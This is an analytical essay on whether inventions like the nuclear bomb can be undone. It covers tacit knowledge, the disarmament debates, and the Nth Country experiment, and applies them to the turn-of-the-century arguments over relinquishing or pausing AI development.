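# "The bomb cannot be uninvented": whether inventions can be undone, and what this means for giving up or pausing AI

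## What the claim says and what it assumes

People often say that a technology, once invented, cannot be abolished, because the knowledge of how to make it remains. They usually give the example of nuclear weapons and say that nobody can "uninvent the bomb". Defenders of nuclear arsenals have relied on this claim for decades. Since 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy urged people to give up some lines of research, critics have also used it against proposals to stop or pause work on artificial intelligence. The nuclear argument is older and more detailed, so it is the better place to find out what the claim assumes.

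A much-quoted version comes from *Living with Nuclear Weapons* (1983), by the Harvard Nuclear Study Group, a team of American defence and international relations scholars. The group compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire, as something that cannot be undone, and wrote: "The atomic fire cannot be extinguished." Donald MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) quotes the line as the conventional wisdom, in a chapter he wrote with his fellow sociologist Graham Spinardi to dispute that view. The Harvard group also drew a practical lesson, which *Time* quoted in *Cooling Off the Nuclear Debate*: "Living with nuclear weapons is our only hope."

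People still make this claim, and Christopher Ford's *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament* (2024) probably gives its most defensible form. Ford, a former US arms control official, argues that if people built nuclear weapons from scratch once, they can do it again, and that the second time would be "vastly easier" because everyone now knows it is possible and many people understand the basics. In *How to Eliminate Nuclear Weapons*, Ward Wilson opposes the weapons but fairly states the practical conclusion their defenders draw, which is that as long as one reckless leader somewhere could build them, everyone else has to keep theirs.

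Written out in full, the argument has four steps.

1. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons.
2. That knowledge is enough to rebuild them.
3. Sooner or later, someone will want to rebuild them.
4. So abolition is impossible, or would last only until somebody cheated.

The first step is close to certain, but every other step could still be false. The surviving knowledge might not be enough if building a bomb also takes skill that has died out. Even if it is enough, nobody might want to use it. And if some government did want to rebuild, abolition could still hold if that government expected its rivals to rebuild just as fast. Different people have defended each of these three possibilities, which are not easy to reconcile.

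### What the textbooks leave out

MacKenzie and Spinardi deny that the surviving knowledge is enough. They distinguish explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store it, copy it and pass it on without meeting, as they do with textbooks, blueprints and computer files. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that nobody has fully written down, and that perhaps nobody could. People pass it on by practising together. MacKenzie and Spinardi give the example of riding a bicycle. Most people who can ride can't explain how they do it, and they teach their children by showing them and letting them make mistakes, rather than by giving them a list of instructions.

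Scientists publish their methods, but published papers were not enough for trained physicists to copy the TEA laser, a type of carbon dioxide gas laser. The sociologist Harry Collins followed their attempts in the early 1970s, and in "The TEA Set" (1974) he found that the groups which built a working laser had almost always visited a group that already had one. He studied only one device, and groups with useful contacts may have had other advantages. Personal contact also cannot be strictly necessary, since the first group to build the laser had nobody to visit, but it spares newcomers the work of reinventing the device.

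Skill of this kind decays when nobody practises it, and dies with its holders if they train no successors. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, survives anything short of social catastrophe if enough people hold copies. MacKenzie and Spinardi give the example of flint knapping, the making of stone tools, which disappeared long ago from industrial societies. Some modern archaeologists believe they have recovered the skill, partly by fitting a finished tool and its discarded flakes back together into the original stone, which gives some idea of how the maker worked. But they cannot be sure that they knap as Palaeolithic people did, and may have created a new skill that produces similar tools.

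The lost flint skill, or something close to it, came back, so the loss was not final. But people had to recover it through fresh trial and error because they had no sufficient set of instructions to follow. MacKenzie and Spinardi use "uninvention" only for this kind of loss, in which people can no longer make a technology by copying and would have to reinvent it. They suggest that a break of about two generations in designing and making nuclear weapons might be enough to cause it. They were blunter in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), where they call the belief that the bomb cannot be uninvented "largely wrong".

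The Harvard group had used the same word, writing that even if every arsenal were gone, "the knowledge of how to reinvent them would remain". MacKenzie answers in a note that this assumes the necessary knowledge would survive intact, which is the point in dispute. Ford's version is harder to answer because it does not depend on copying. If the first builders managed without predecessors, later ones can too, and they will know that the bomb works. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that regaining a lost skill is "not necessarily any easier" than first acquiring it, though they concede that earlier programmes leave useful information about how hard the task is.

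So both sides think that rebuilding would be possible but would take time and money. Ford accepts that the time and cost of rearming are matters of degree. The degree matters a lot, because a ban that a cheat could break in a month is very different from one that would take ten years to break, yet "the knowledge remains" is true under either.

### Several things under one name

In this claim, "the bomb" covers several things that can disappear separately. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Nick Ritchie (2023) treats disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions. Here it helps to separate written knowledge, skill, objects and materials, use, and the wish to have the invention.

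Written knowledge lasts. MacKenzie called it "effectively immortal" in the *London Review of Books* in 1997, and attempts to suppress it have gone badly. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It lost, and the case drew attention to the article and made some of its guesses look official. Skill, by contrast, lasts only as long as the people who have it and the people they train.

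Objects and materials decay at very different rates. Sophisticated warheads depend on tritium, a radioactive gas that strengthens the explosion, and half of any stock decays in just over twelve years. In the same article MacKenzie cites published figures suggesting that a modern warhead whose tritium had run down might give less than 1 per cent of its intended yield. A hidden arsenal would therefore deteriorate. Fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium without which no nuclear weapon can work, is much more of a problem because it lasts and governments have been careless with it. At the time, American records showed 2.8 tons of plutonium that nobody could find, though nobody seriously thought it had been stolen.

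People can stop using a technology while the knowledge, the skill and the objects all remain. The desire to have it can also fade or return, regardless of what has happened to the rest.

### Abandoned, though not forgotten

In a talk for the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, Ward Wilson agrees that it is "absolutely true" that nobody can disinvent nuclear weapons. He argues that this is beside the point, because nobody has ever disinvented any technology. He says people abandon technologies when something better arrives or when they realize the technologies were a bad idea. His example is the penny-farthing, a bicycle with one huge wheel and one tiny one, which was hard to mount and dangerous to fall off. Riders gave it up once there were bicycles with two equal wheels, without anyone having to forget how to make a penny-farthing.

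After the film *Oppenheimer* came out, the American news site Common Dreams published an essay that extends the point with more cases. The Stanley company sold more than ten thousand steam cars between 1897 and 1927, and they are now museum pieces. The physicist Edward Teller wanted to dig seaports with hydrogen bombs, and other physicists spent years designing a rocket powered by a series of nuclear explosions. Those ideas are still in libraries, since people keep knowledge even when it is useless to them. Outside museums, they keep machines only while the machines are worth having.

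This seems right as history, and it means that a weapon need not survive just because the knowledge of how to make it does. Whether nuclear weapons are like penny-farthings is a separate question. Wilson argues that they are clumsy, because fallout can blow back over one's own troops and most targets are no bigger than a building. He adds that in 68 years no government had found an occasion on which it really wanted to use one. MacKenzie made a more careful case in the *London Review of Books*. Most American warheads of the Cold War were for stopping Soviet tank armies, hitting missiles in their silos, and odder jobs such as sinking submarines with nuclear depth charges. Precision weapons with ordinary explosives could soon do much of that work.

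Governments do not act as though nuclear weapons were useless. Geoff Wilson, Preble and Ruiz, who are critics of current American nuclear policy, report in *Gambling on Armageddon* (2025) that "the world's nuclear powers are rearming". Ford points to the Russian and Chinese build-ups and says that states acquire these weapons because they perceive a need for them. The 68 years without a nuclear strike do not show that the weapons are useless, since a government that keeps warheads to deter an attack is already getting what it wants from them. The comparison with bicycles also fails because the better bicycle was better for everyone who rode one, whereas precision weapons benefit the states that have them in quantity and give weaker states a new reason to want the bomb. In *Weapons Reconstitution and Strategic Stability*, Ford (2011) gives the case of a country that fears a neighbour's overwhelming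 conventional forces. It might build nuclear weapons even knowing that others would then do the same, because its alternative is to face that neighbour without them.

Ward Wilson answers that the attachment is mostly psychological and could change, much as opinion about smoking changed once people knew the facts. It could, but so far it hasn't. Governments still want the bomb, and whether people remember or forget the physics doesn't explain why.

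Wilson's position has a further difficulty. Asked about a rogue leader who builds a bomb in secret after everyone else has disarmed, he replies that the former nuclear powers would rebuild their arsenals in about six months, or perhaps in as little as 90 days. Here he is assuming that the knowledge, and much of the skill, would survive.

### Deterrence with nothing in the silo

The American writer Jonathan Schell had based a plan for disarmament on that reply. He agreed that humanity could never forget how to make nuclear weapons. Roy McFarlane's (1984) review of *The Abolition* explains that Schell's earlier book treated disarmament as a way of gaining time. If countries take the warheads off their missiles, annihilation is as far away as the time it takes to put them back. If they also dismantle the warheads, that time grows to months or years.

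In *The Abolition* (1984), Schell argued that the surviving knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons could help enforce a ban on them. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford 2010) sets out the reasoning. If one state began to rebuild after all had disarmed, the others would use the same knowledge to rebuild too, and the cheat would return to the old balance of terror with no advantage. Foreseeing this, it would not start. In Schell's words, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint." The treaty would allow considerable preparations for making the weapons, but regulate them so that each state stayed at an agreed level of readiness. Schell wanted to abolish the weapons without needing a world government to police the ban. The idea had a forerunner in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan to put nuclear plants under an international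 authority and spread them among countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, the others could do the same.

In *The Power of Abolition* (2009), Schell still says that the latent capacity to make nuclear weapons "can never be entirely erased". He also still wants to abolish them, and then to take further steps "below zero" to strengthen abolition.

People have disagreed about how fast a disarmed state could rearm. One reader who defended Schell in *The New York Review of Books* in October 1984 spoke of about a month. The British scientist Lord Zuckerman replied that no country that had got rid of all its weapons could rearm in that time, and that the nuclear powers were not going to get rid of them anyway. Ford later developed the point about time. In a passage quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, he warns that a state that has long stopped designing such weapons may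 find it "terribly hard to re-learn" the work, and that there are many levels of knowledge to lose. Some experts told him that a workforce with no experience of building or testing present American warheads might hardly be able to reproduce them quickly and reliably. The designers describe their work as a craft passed down by something like apprenticeship. According to the Institute for Policy Studies' *True or False*, they repeatedly told Ford that "you've got to do it" to learn it.

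The people who said this had jobs to protect, but there was also evidence for it. Ford (2010), in *Is "Weaponless Deterrence" Possible?*, notes that the United States had trouble restarting production of plutonium cores and remaking special materials for an ageing warhead, the W-76, in the early 2000s. The country still had thousands of warheads and a working weapons establishment at the time.

Ford's other objections would stand even if relearning were easy. In a crisis, each state would be tempted to start rebuilding early for fear of losing the race, and the winner might be tempted to strike before the others had finished. But only the doubt about relearning bears on the original claim. Foreign Policy In Focus sees that doubt as good news, because if nuclear knowledge fades without use, it is less of a barrier to disarmament than people suppose.

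That is only partly right, because losing the skill would slow down both a state that cheated and the states that were supposed to respond. A state that had secretly kept a small team in practice would gain a long lead. Schell's plan requires states to keep the skill that uninvention requires them to lose, so a supporter of abolition has to choose between the two or find a compromise. Much would depend on the kind of weapon. Ford notes that crude bombs for use against cities would be easier to rebuild than accurate weapons for use against hardened military targets. The ability to make a crude bomb might therefore long outlast the ability to make a modern warhead, both for the states enforcing a ban and for the state breaking it.

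## Nuclear weapons: the argument that they could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi's case depends on whether building a nuclear weapon requires skill that nobody has written down. Their *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, which appeared in a sociology journal in 1995 and in MacKenzie's book a year later, draws on the history of the first bomb, interviews with weapon designers, and the record of the countries that built bombs afterwards. This evidence varies widely in quality, and they say it strongly suggests, but does not prove, that the skill matters.

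### Why Los Alamos grew

The physicists who planned the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos thought the hard part would be producing the fissile material. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought the bomb would be easy to build once there was enough plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the director, wrote in May 1942 that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants, plus five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

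Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site. Most of the rest came from practical problems that were harder than they had first looked. The basic idea of the bomb already existed by April 1943, when new recruits heard it explained in five lectures, but the laboratory lacked experience in metallurgy, explosives, electronics and precision engineering. It even hired an entomologist, because biologists were good at handling tiny samples. When the physicists had to work in a branch of physics they knew less well, their early efforts were "too formal and mathematical". Geoffrey Taylor, a British visitor with long experience in the field, supplied much of the intuition they lacked.

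So knowing the physics was not enough, but the missing knowledge need not have been tacit. Some of it may have been written knowledge from metallurgy and engineering, which later builders could look up. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the record suggests that the missing knowledge was tacit, but they admit that historians of the project had not been asking this question.

### What the designers could not write down

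By the 1980s weapon design had become fairly routine. Designers had some of the fastest computers in the world and programs of up to a million lines. If written knowledge could ever replace experience, it should have done so here. To find out whether it had, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired laboratory staff about unclassified matters. Most were from Los Alamos and Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory.

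The designers said that experience was still essential. One reckoned that the programs explained 95 per cent of the physics at best, and sometimes only 50. Designers thought a prediction of explosive power was pretty good if it came within 25 per cent of the measured result. They therefore relied on a feel for which parts of a calculation to trust, developed over years of comparing calculations with test explosions. One tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". A newcomer with the right background in physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. In the late 1980s the United States had about fifty good designers by one estimate and about seventy by another.

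Manufacturing depended on judgment too. Workers in the plants learned to fill in what the specifications left out. When a part was nicked or scratched, somebody had to decide whether it mattered, and Livermore's designers dealt with 150 to 200 such questions a month for each weapon system.

Many of the people who said this had a motive, because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and a ban looks more dangerous if nothing can replace the experience that tests provide. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban also accepted the role of judgment, as did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. That is a good reply to the suspicion of lobbying. But nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact, highly refined warheads with little margin for error, and one of them said that much of the physics of nuclear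 weapons is "quite forgiving". The interviews are therefore better evidence about modern warheads than about crude bombs.

### The countries that came later

The Soviet Union had about as much written help as any later builder could hope for. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the first American bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, decided to copy it. Even with Stalin's full backing, the job took four years, slightly longer than the American project. Khariton at first asked for 70 people, and officials wondered why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. According to Khariton, his scientists and engineers "had to do all the same calculations and experiments".

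Britain also set out to copy the American bomb, and it had people who had worked on the bomb as well as descriptions of it. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the work. In 1944 planners had imagined an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The team knew what the finished bomb should be like but often did not know how to make it, and they eventually changed the design.

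| Country | Work began | First atomic test | Years taken | First hydrogen bomb test | Help from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 | None existed |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | Fuchs's description; tried to copy |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 | Los Alamos veterans; tried to copy |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 | No known attempt to copy |
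| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | 1967 | Some Soviet training and data; no known attempt to copy |
| Iraq | mid-1970s | none by 1991 | – | – | Bought equipment and programs abroad |

China's effort involved several hundred thousand people. Soviet advisers helped with reactors and general training, but the Chinese remembered the weapon designers among them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". Pakistan reportedly had a complete Chinese design and still took several years to master it, though one of MacKenzie and Spinardi's sources doubted this account.

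Iraq started late and tried to buy what earlier builders had needed to learn. It searched the scientific literature thoroughly, bought specialised machines from Western companies, and had plenty of money and computing power. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found at least five bomb designs but no final one. One assessment called the "lack of skilled personnel" the programme's great weakness. But Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which pushed the programme towards a harder way of getting fissile material, and some of Iraq's purchases never arrived. Money and machines did not produce a bomb quickly, but because of these other problems, the case doesn't show how much of the delay came from missing skill.

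### How much of the delay was skill

The same difficulty affects most of the table. Every country in it had to make its own fissile material while it worked on the weapon, and making the material was usually the much bigger job. The American plutonium reactors alone needed 45,000 construction workers at the peak. Later programmes also had less money than the American one, and often less urgency. British managers had to compete with other parts of government for skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can work out from these dates how long it takes to design a bomb.

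Two other facts count against MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. The first is that, as far as they could find out, every country's first test worked. If the skill were so local and hard to acquire, we would expect more beginners to fail. They may have succeeded because they were careful, since fissile material cost so much that nobody had a reason to economise on the rest. The second is that most later countries got from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the Americans. The Americans took seven years, the Soviet Union four, Britain five and China three. Only France was slower, at eight. Political opposition and doubts about feasibility had held the Americans back, and there is some dispute about whether the first Soviet and British devices were true hydrogen bombs. Even so, MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that tacit knowledge may matter less for this step.

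Livermore is probably the clearest case. When it opened in September 1952, it had formal access to Los Alamos's documents and could draw on the national stock of fissile material. But few of its staff had designed a weapon, and the two laboratories were on bad terms, so Los Alamos staff taught them little in person. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed, and one left the tower that held the device still standing. It had no successful test until March 1955. Livermore seems to have had everything except experience, although it had also chosen not to copy Los Alamos, and new ideas fail more often than old ones.

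The cases strongly suggest that a newcomer with a good description would still have to do the work. They do not show how much work would remain for a country that already had the fissile material and wanted only a simple bomb.

### The Nth Country Experiment

People who think the written knowledge is enough often point to a secret American project of the 1960s. Officials worried about which countries would get the bomb next, up to some unknown "nth" country. The project aimed to find out whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design from unclassified sources (quoted in Nautilus, 2026).

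Livermore began the experiment in the spring of 1964 with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use published literature and the laboratory's computers but no secret information. By the time the project ended in April 1967, they had a complete design on paper, which had taken about three person-years of work.

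Nobody built the design, and opinions differ on whether it would have worked. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, pointed out that the censored report contains no statement that the design would work. In the uncensored passages, Livermore's reviewers thought the newcomers were too confident about its explosive power. Wellerstein concluded that it was unwarranted, and perhaps misleading, to cite the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design. The best evidence that the design would have worked was Dobson's recollection that a senior colleague, James Frank, told him it would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

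Documents released since then make it more likely that the experiment succeeded, a claim that had rested on one man's recollection. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that gets official papers declassified, published a State Department notice saying that the three had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". Frank also told official audiences that the experiment had succeeded. The technical grounds for that verdict are still secret.

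If the design was sound, it is strong evidence against the view that a designer must learn from another designer. MacKenzie and Spinardi did not quite hold that view. They knew that students, and scientists waiting for security clearance, had drafted roughly feasible designs, and they asked what it would take to turn such a design into a working weapon. The experiment did not test that step. Its report assumed that the imaginary country had explosives plants, workshops and a plutonium industry employing several hundred people. Wellerstein says that designing a bomb on paper is far easier than producing the material and making the parts.

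The organisers also tried to keep tacit knowledge from reaching the physicists. They made them communicate with their supervisors only in writing, since an expert's raised eyebrows could have told them they were on the wrong track. When someone later asked whether just any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. The National Security Archive reports that these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

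### What uninvention would take

The experiment also illustrates one of the limits that MacKenzie and Spinardi put on their own argument. However much skill disappears, people are unlikely to forget that nuclear weapons work. The three physicists knew from the start that a bomb was possible, whereas the wartime scientists had not. Knowing which approaches had worked for the Americans also saved the Soviet Union effort, because it could pursue fewer in parallel. Britain's test in 1952 helped persuade the French that a bomb was not only for superpowers, and China's in 1964 did the same for poorer countries.

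Other industries would also keep some of the skill alive. Nuclear power stations train people to handle radioactive metals and predict how they behave, and mining companies and armies employ experts in explosives. There may also be an easier route that nobody has tried. Past programmes were meant to lead from the first bomb to a sophisticated arsenal, so they may have involved more work than a government or terrorist group would need to do to build a crude weapon. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that anyone with the fissile material could make one with ordinary tools. In the 1980s he put his name to a more cautious assessment that gave much more weight to the skills required. MacKenzie and Spinardi prefer the later view but say they cannot rule out the earlier one.

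For these reasons they do not think that forgetting how to build the weapons would be enough. Governments would also have to keep control of fissile material, and states would have to stop wanting the weapons. They complain that policy has concentrated on the material, perhaps because it can be locked up. Building a bomb takes more than fissile material. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, lists physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, money, and institutions able to run a huge construction project, and he calls his list incomplete.

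Losing the skill would make building a bomb slower. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare this loss to friction, which slows things down and can steady an unstable situation. If a country had to spend years and employ thousands of people, inspectors and intelligence agencies would have a fair chance of noticing, though someone would still have to act on the warning. The record of detection is mixed. Outside estimates of South Africa's secret programme were broadly right, but American agencies underrated Iraq's in the late 1980s despite plenty of evidence.

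### After the tests stopped

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought deliberate uninvention was unlikely, but that governments might lose much of the skill by accident. The United States had stopped testing in 1992, and its experienced designers were growing old. During an earlier voluntary halt to testing, from 1958 to 1961, some senior staff left Livermore and Los Alamos, and those who remained came to trust their computer programs more. One veteran recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". After testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on their weapons.

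That episode lasted only three years, and the laboratories recovered. But it suggests that people may not notice they are losing a skill, because they can grow more confident as they become less competent. In 1993 Los Alamos gathered 22 current and retired staff to discuss its future, and one of them worried that there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons". The same speaker suggested that, without tests, the country should consider giving up its ability to design nuclear weapons altogether.

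The government decided instead to spend heavily on keeping it. Ritchie describes how the whole American weapons system began to deteriorate in the 1990s. Senior officials lost interest, nuclear careers became less popular, and important factories closed. By one official estimate, replacing the lost production capabilities would take at least 12 years. Congress became alarmed, and the laboratories got new experimental machines and computers to maintain the existing warheads without exploding any.

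The sociologist Benjamin Sims, who worked at Los Alamos, reconsidered the uninvention argument in 2007. He found that the relevant skill was spread over many specialties rather than held by a few dozen designers, and that it had changed since testing ended but not vanished. On his view, the skill would die out only if the laboratories closed. A later study by Sims and Christopher Henke, which Ritchie uses, describes how the system's equipment, organisation and sense of purpose all need constant repair just to keep old warheads as they are.

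Sims's finding seriously weakens the idea of accidental uninvention, at least for a rich country determined to keep its arsenal. Yet the skill of underground testing does seem to have been lost. From 1993 the government required the laboratories to be able to carry out a test within two to three years. They ran exercises and kept a list of retired experts to call on, but a 2021 Johns Hopkins University study found that the test teams had scattered and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. It quoted John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, who said that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". Another analyst counted 15 specialties that a test would need. The instructions and many of the buildings still existed, but few people had experience of testing.

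This is also a problem for Schell's plan, in which disarmed states would deter one another by staying ready to rebuild. If the United States struggled to stay ready for a single test while it had thousands of warheads and laboratories staffed with weapon scientists, a disarmed country would find it harder to stay ready to rebuild an arsenal. Ritchie thinks the political will to pay for this readiness would also fade.

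### Taking apart the whole system

Ritchie treats the loss of skill as one part of a larger process. He borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, a society stops making or using something, but the people, plants and organisations behind it remain, so starting again is fairly easy. In strong decline, these have also decayed or moved to other work. A country that dismantled its warheads but kept its laboratories would be in weak decline. One that also closed the laboratories, disposed of the fissile material and came to see the weapons as shameful would find it much harder to rearm. Rearming would be harder still without nuclear power stations, though many countries want those for other reasons.

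The United States tried some of this after the Soviet Union collapsed. It paid to destroy Soviet weapons and store fissile material. It also helped set up science centres in Moscow and Kyiv to give weapon scientists other work, because it feared that they would take their expertise abroad. US officials would have had less reason to worry about this if they had believed that anyone could learn to build a bomb from published sources.

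Ritchie does not claim that disarmament could be completely irreversible. A state that wanted the weapons badly enough, whatever the time and cost, could probably rebuild them. Ford agrees, and says that disarmers should stop using the word "irreversible". His stronger objection is that making rearmament difficult may be a bad idea. A country that faces destruction and has no other defence might need to rearm, and governments may disarm more readily if they can change their minds. When the American government reduced its arsenal after the Cold War, for example, it kept some retired warheads in storage as insurance. Ford thinks it would otherwise have cut its deployed forces more slowly.

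That example is persuasive about storing warheads, but it is weak evidence about skill, since nobody has to remember how to make a weapon that is still in the warehouse. Ford's worry about factories is more relevant. He argues that the United States let its capacity to make new warheads shrink so far that Russia and China now feel freer to build up their own. If he is right, it is dangerous for one country to lose its skill and equipment while its rivals keep theirs. An abolition treaty would have to make sure that they all lost them at about the same pace, which would be very hard to verify.

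Ford's view of what makes disarmament last is closer to MacKenzie and Spinardi's than one might expect. He thinks politics matters more than clever treaty clauses. Argentina and Brazil ended their early nuclear weapons programmes after their military governments fell and relations between them improved. South Africa took apart a small arsenal as white minority rule was ending and the Communist threat its government feared was disappearing. The people who built those weapons presumably still knew how to make them.

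## Calls to give up or pause AI, and the reply that it is too late

In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy asked people to give up some research in genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines from single atoms and molecules) and robotics, which for him included intelligent machines. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030.

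### Stopping before the invention

Joy thought these technologies were more dangerous than nuclear weapons, mainly because their products could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered germ or a tiny self-copying machine could keep spreading after someone released it. Small groups or even individuals might also be able to use the new technologies, whereas a nuclear weapon required secret information and raw materials that almost nobody could obtain. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote. Companies were also developing the technologies for profit, so many people had a reason to continue the work.

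Joy pointed out that somebody has to mine and refine uranium, while anyone can copy ideas: "Once they are out, they are out." But he offered no evidence that people could fully write down the skill needed to engineer a germ or build a thinking machine, an assumption about knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi had already attacked in the nuclear case. If they can't, lone individuals are less dangerous than he feared, and a mistake might be easier to undo.

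He decided that defences against the new technologies would come too late or be just as dangerous. The only alternative he saw was relinquishment, which he described as limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, though he never listed which kinds.

Joy concluded from the history of the atomic bomb that a project can outlast its purpose. The scientists at Los Alamos set out to build the bomb before Hitler did, but they continued after Germany surrendered, even though some of them thought the work should stop. Joy attributed this mostly to momentum, since the first test was close. Governments then had very little time to prevent an arms race. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which he saw as a form of relinquishment, led to an American proposal at the United Nations in 1946, but the UN never adopted the proposal, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later. Joy feared that self-copying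 machines might arrive with even less warning, because the last step to building one could be small and sudden.

His hopeful example was biological weapons, which the United States had stopped developing without waiting for anyone else, because they would take enormous effort to create but others could then copy them easily. An international ban followed in 1972. Joy wanted similar checks on the new technologies, on a scale nobody had tried, and he expected them to be hard. Nuclear tests gave off radioactivity that outsiders could measure, and military nuclear work was fairly separate from civilian work. Genetic engineering and robotics had no such dividing line, so inspectors would find it harder to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. Companies would have to open their laboratories and computer networks to inspection, so he proposed new protection for their intellectual property. He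 also wanted scientists to adopt something like the doctors' Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle when necessary.

This was optimistic. The 1972 ban had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a large biological weapons programme.

Joy wanted to stop before there was anything to uninvent, so the claim that nobody can uninvent a technology does not answer him. He more or less agreed with that claim, and it was his reason for acting early. To answer him, his critics had to show that somebody would invent these technologies whatever anyone else decided, or that people would be worse off without them.

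### The replies to Joy

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, used both arguments. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted that the dangers were real and said he often defended Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible. But he did not think anyone could abandon a whole field. He called nanotechnology "the inevitable result" of a long trend towards making things smaller. Many separate projects were pursuing it for different purposes, so there was no single programme to close. He thought a ban would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people, such as terrorists. He also thought a ban would be wrong because it would deny treatments to people with cancer and other diseases, and that giving up the technology alone would be ruinous for any country or company.

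Kurzweil did support what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. Researchers could agree, for example, not to build machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment, or they could design machines that had to fetch their copying instructions from a secure central computer. He also wanted ethical guidelines, regulators, computer-assisted surveillance and technical defences, and was somewhat reassured that antivirus software had kept the damage from computer viruses small. Kurzweil said he and Joy disagreed about how finely to draw the line. Joy had not said where he would draw it, so their views may have been closer than they sounded.

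Kurzweil's point about secret work is serious, but he did not consider how much slower that work would be. People who cannot publish, hire openly or sell what they make would probably take longer, and a long delay is worthwhile when the technology is dangerous.

Max More had already replied more harshly in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). More was a philosopher at Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits. He put the chance of relinquishment succeeding worldwide at "practically zero". He argued that six billion people would never agree to it, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which were easier to detect than the new technologies. If only responsible people gave up the research, he argued, they would be disarming themselves, so he wanted open societies to go faster and develop defences first. He also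 called relinquishment "ethically appalling", because billions of people were suffering from illnesses that the new technologies might cure. Even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, he wrote, that would not make it the most ethical choice.

Few people would go that far. His nuclear comparison is also weaker than it looks. Governments limited the spread of nuclear weapons to a handful of countries, and South Africa, Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear weapons programmes.

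*A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), by John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, makes a different objection, that forecasts like Joy's look only at the technology and leave out the society around it. In the 1950s people expected every home to have a small nuclear power plant. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power, even though people still knew how to build reactors. A longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), adds that in 1974 experts were still predicting some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were about 100. Genetically modified crops had also seemed unstoppable until consumers began to boycott them.

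Kurzweil and More said broad relinquishment was neither feasible nor desirable. Brown and Duguid did not directly deny that it was feasible or desirable. They were arguing against Joy's belief that technology was advancing rapidly with nothing to restrain it, but their argument also counts against Kurzweil, who inferred from an engineering trend that nanotechnology was inevitable. If protest and regulation could stop thousands of power stations from being built, such a trend does not determine what people will build.

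They forecast AI badly, writing that computer science was about as far as ever from matching the learning and language of a five-year-old child, and that worries about robots were premature. Computers that hold conversations are now commonplace, and the social brakes did not stop companies from building them. Reactors and genetically modified crops met early objections from neighbours and customers who could obstruct them. AI had fewer such opponents for most of the two decades after that forecast.

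### The genie in the Senate

By 2023, millions of people were already using the AI systems under debate. Over the next two years, a US Senate subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) identified the idea that AI is inevitable as one of the main themes in what the speakers said.

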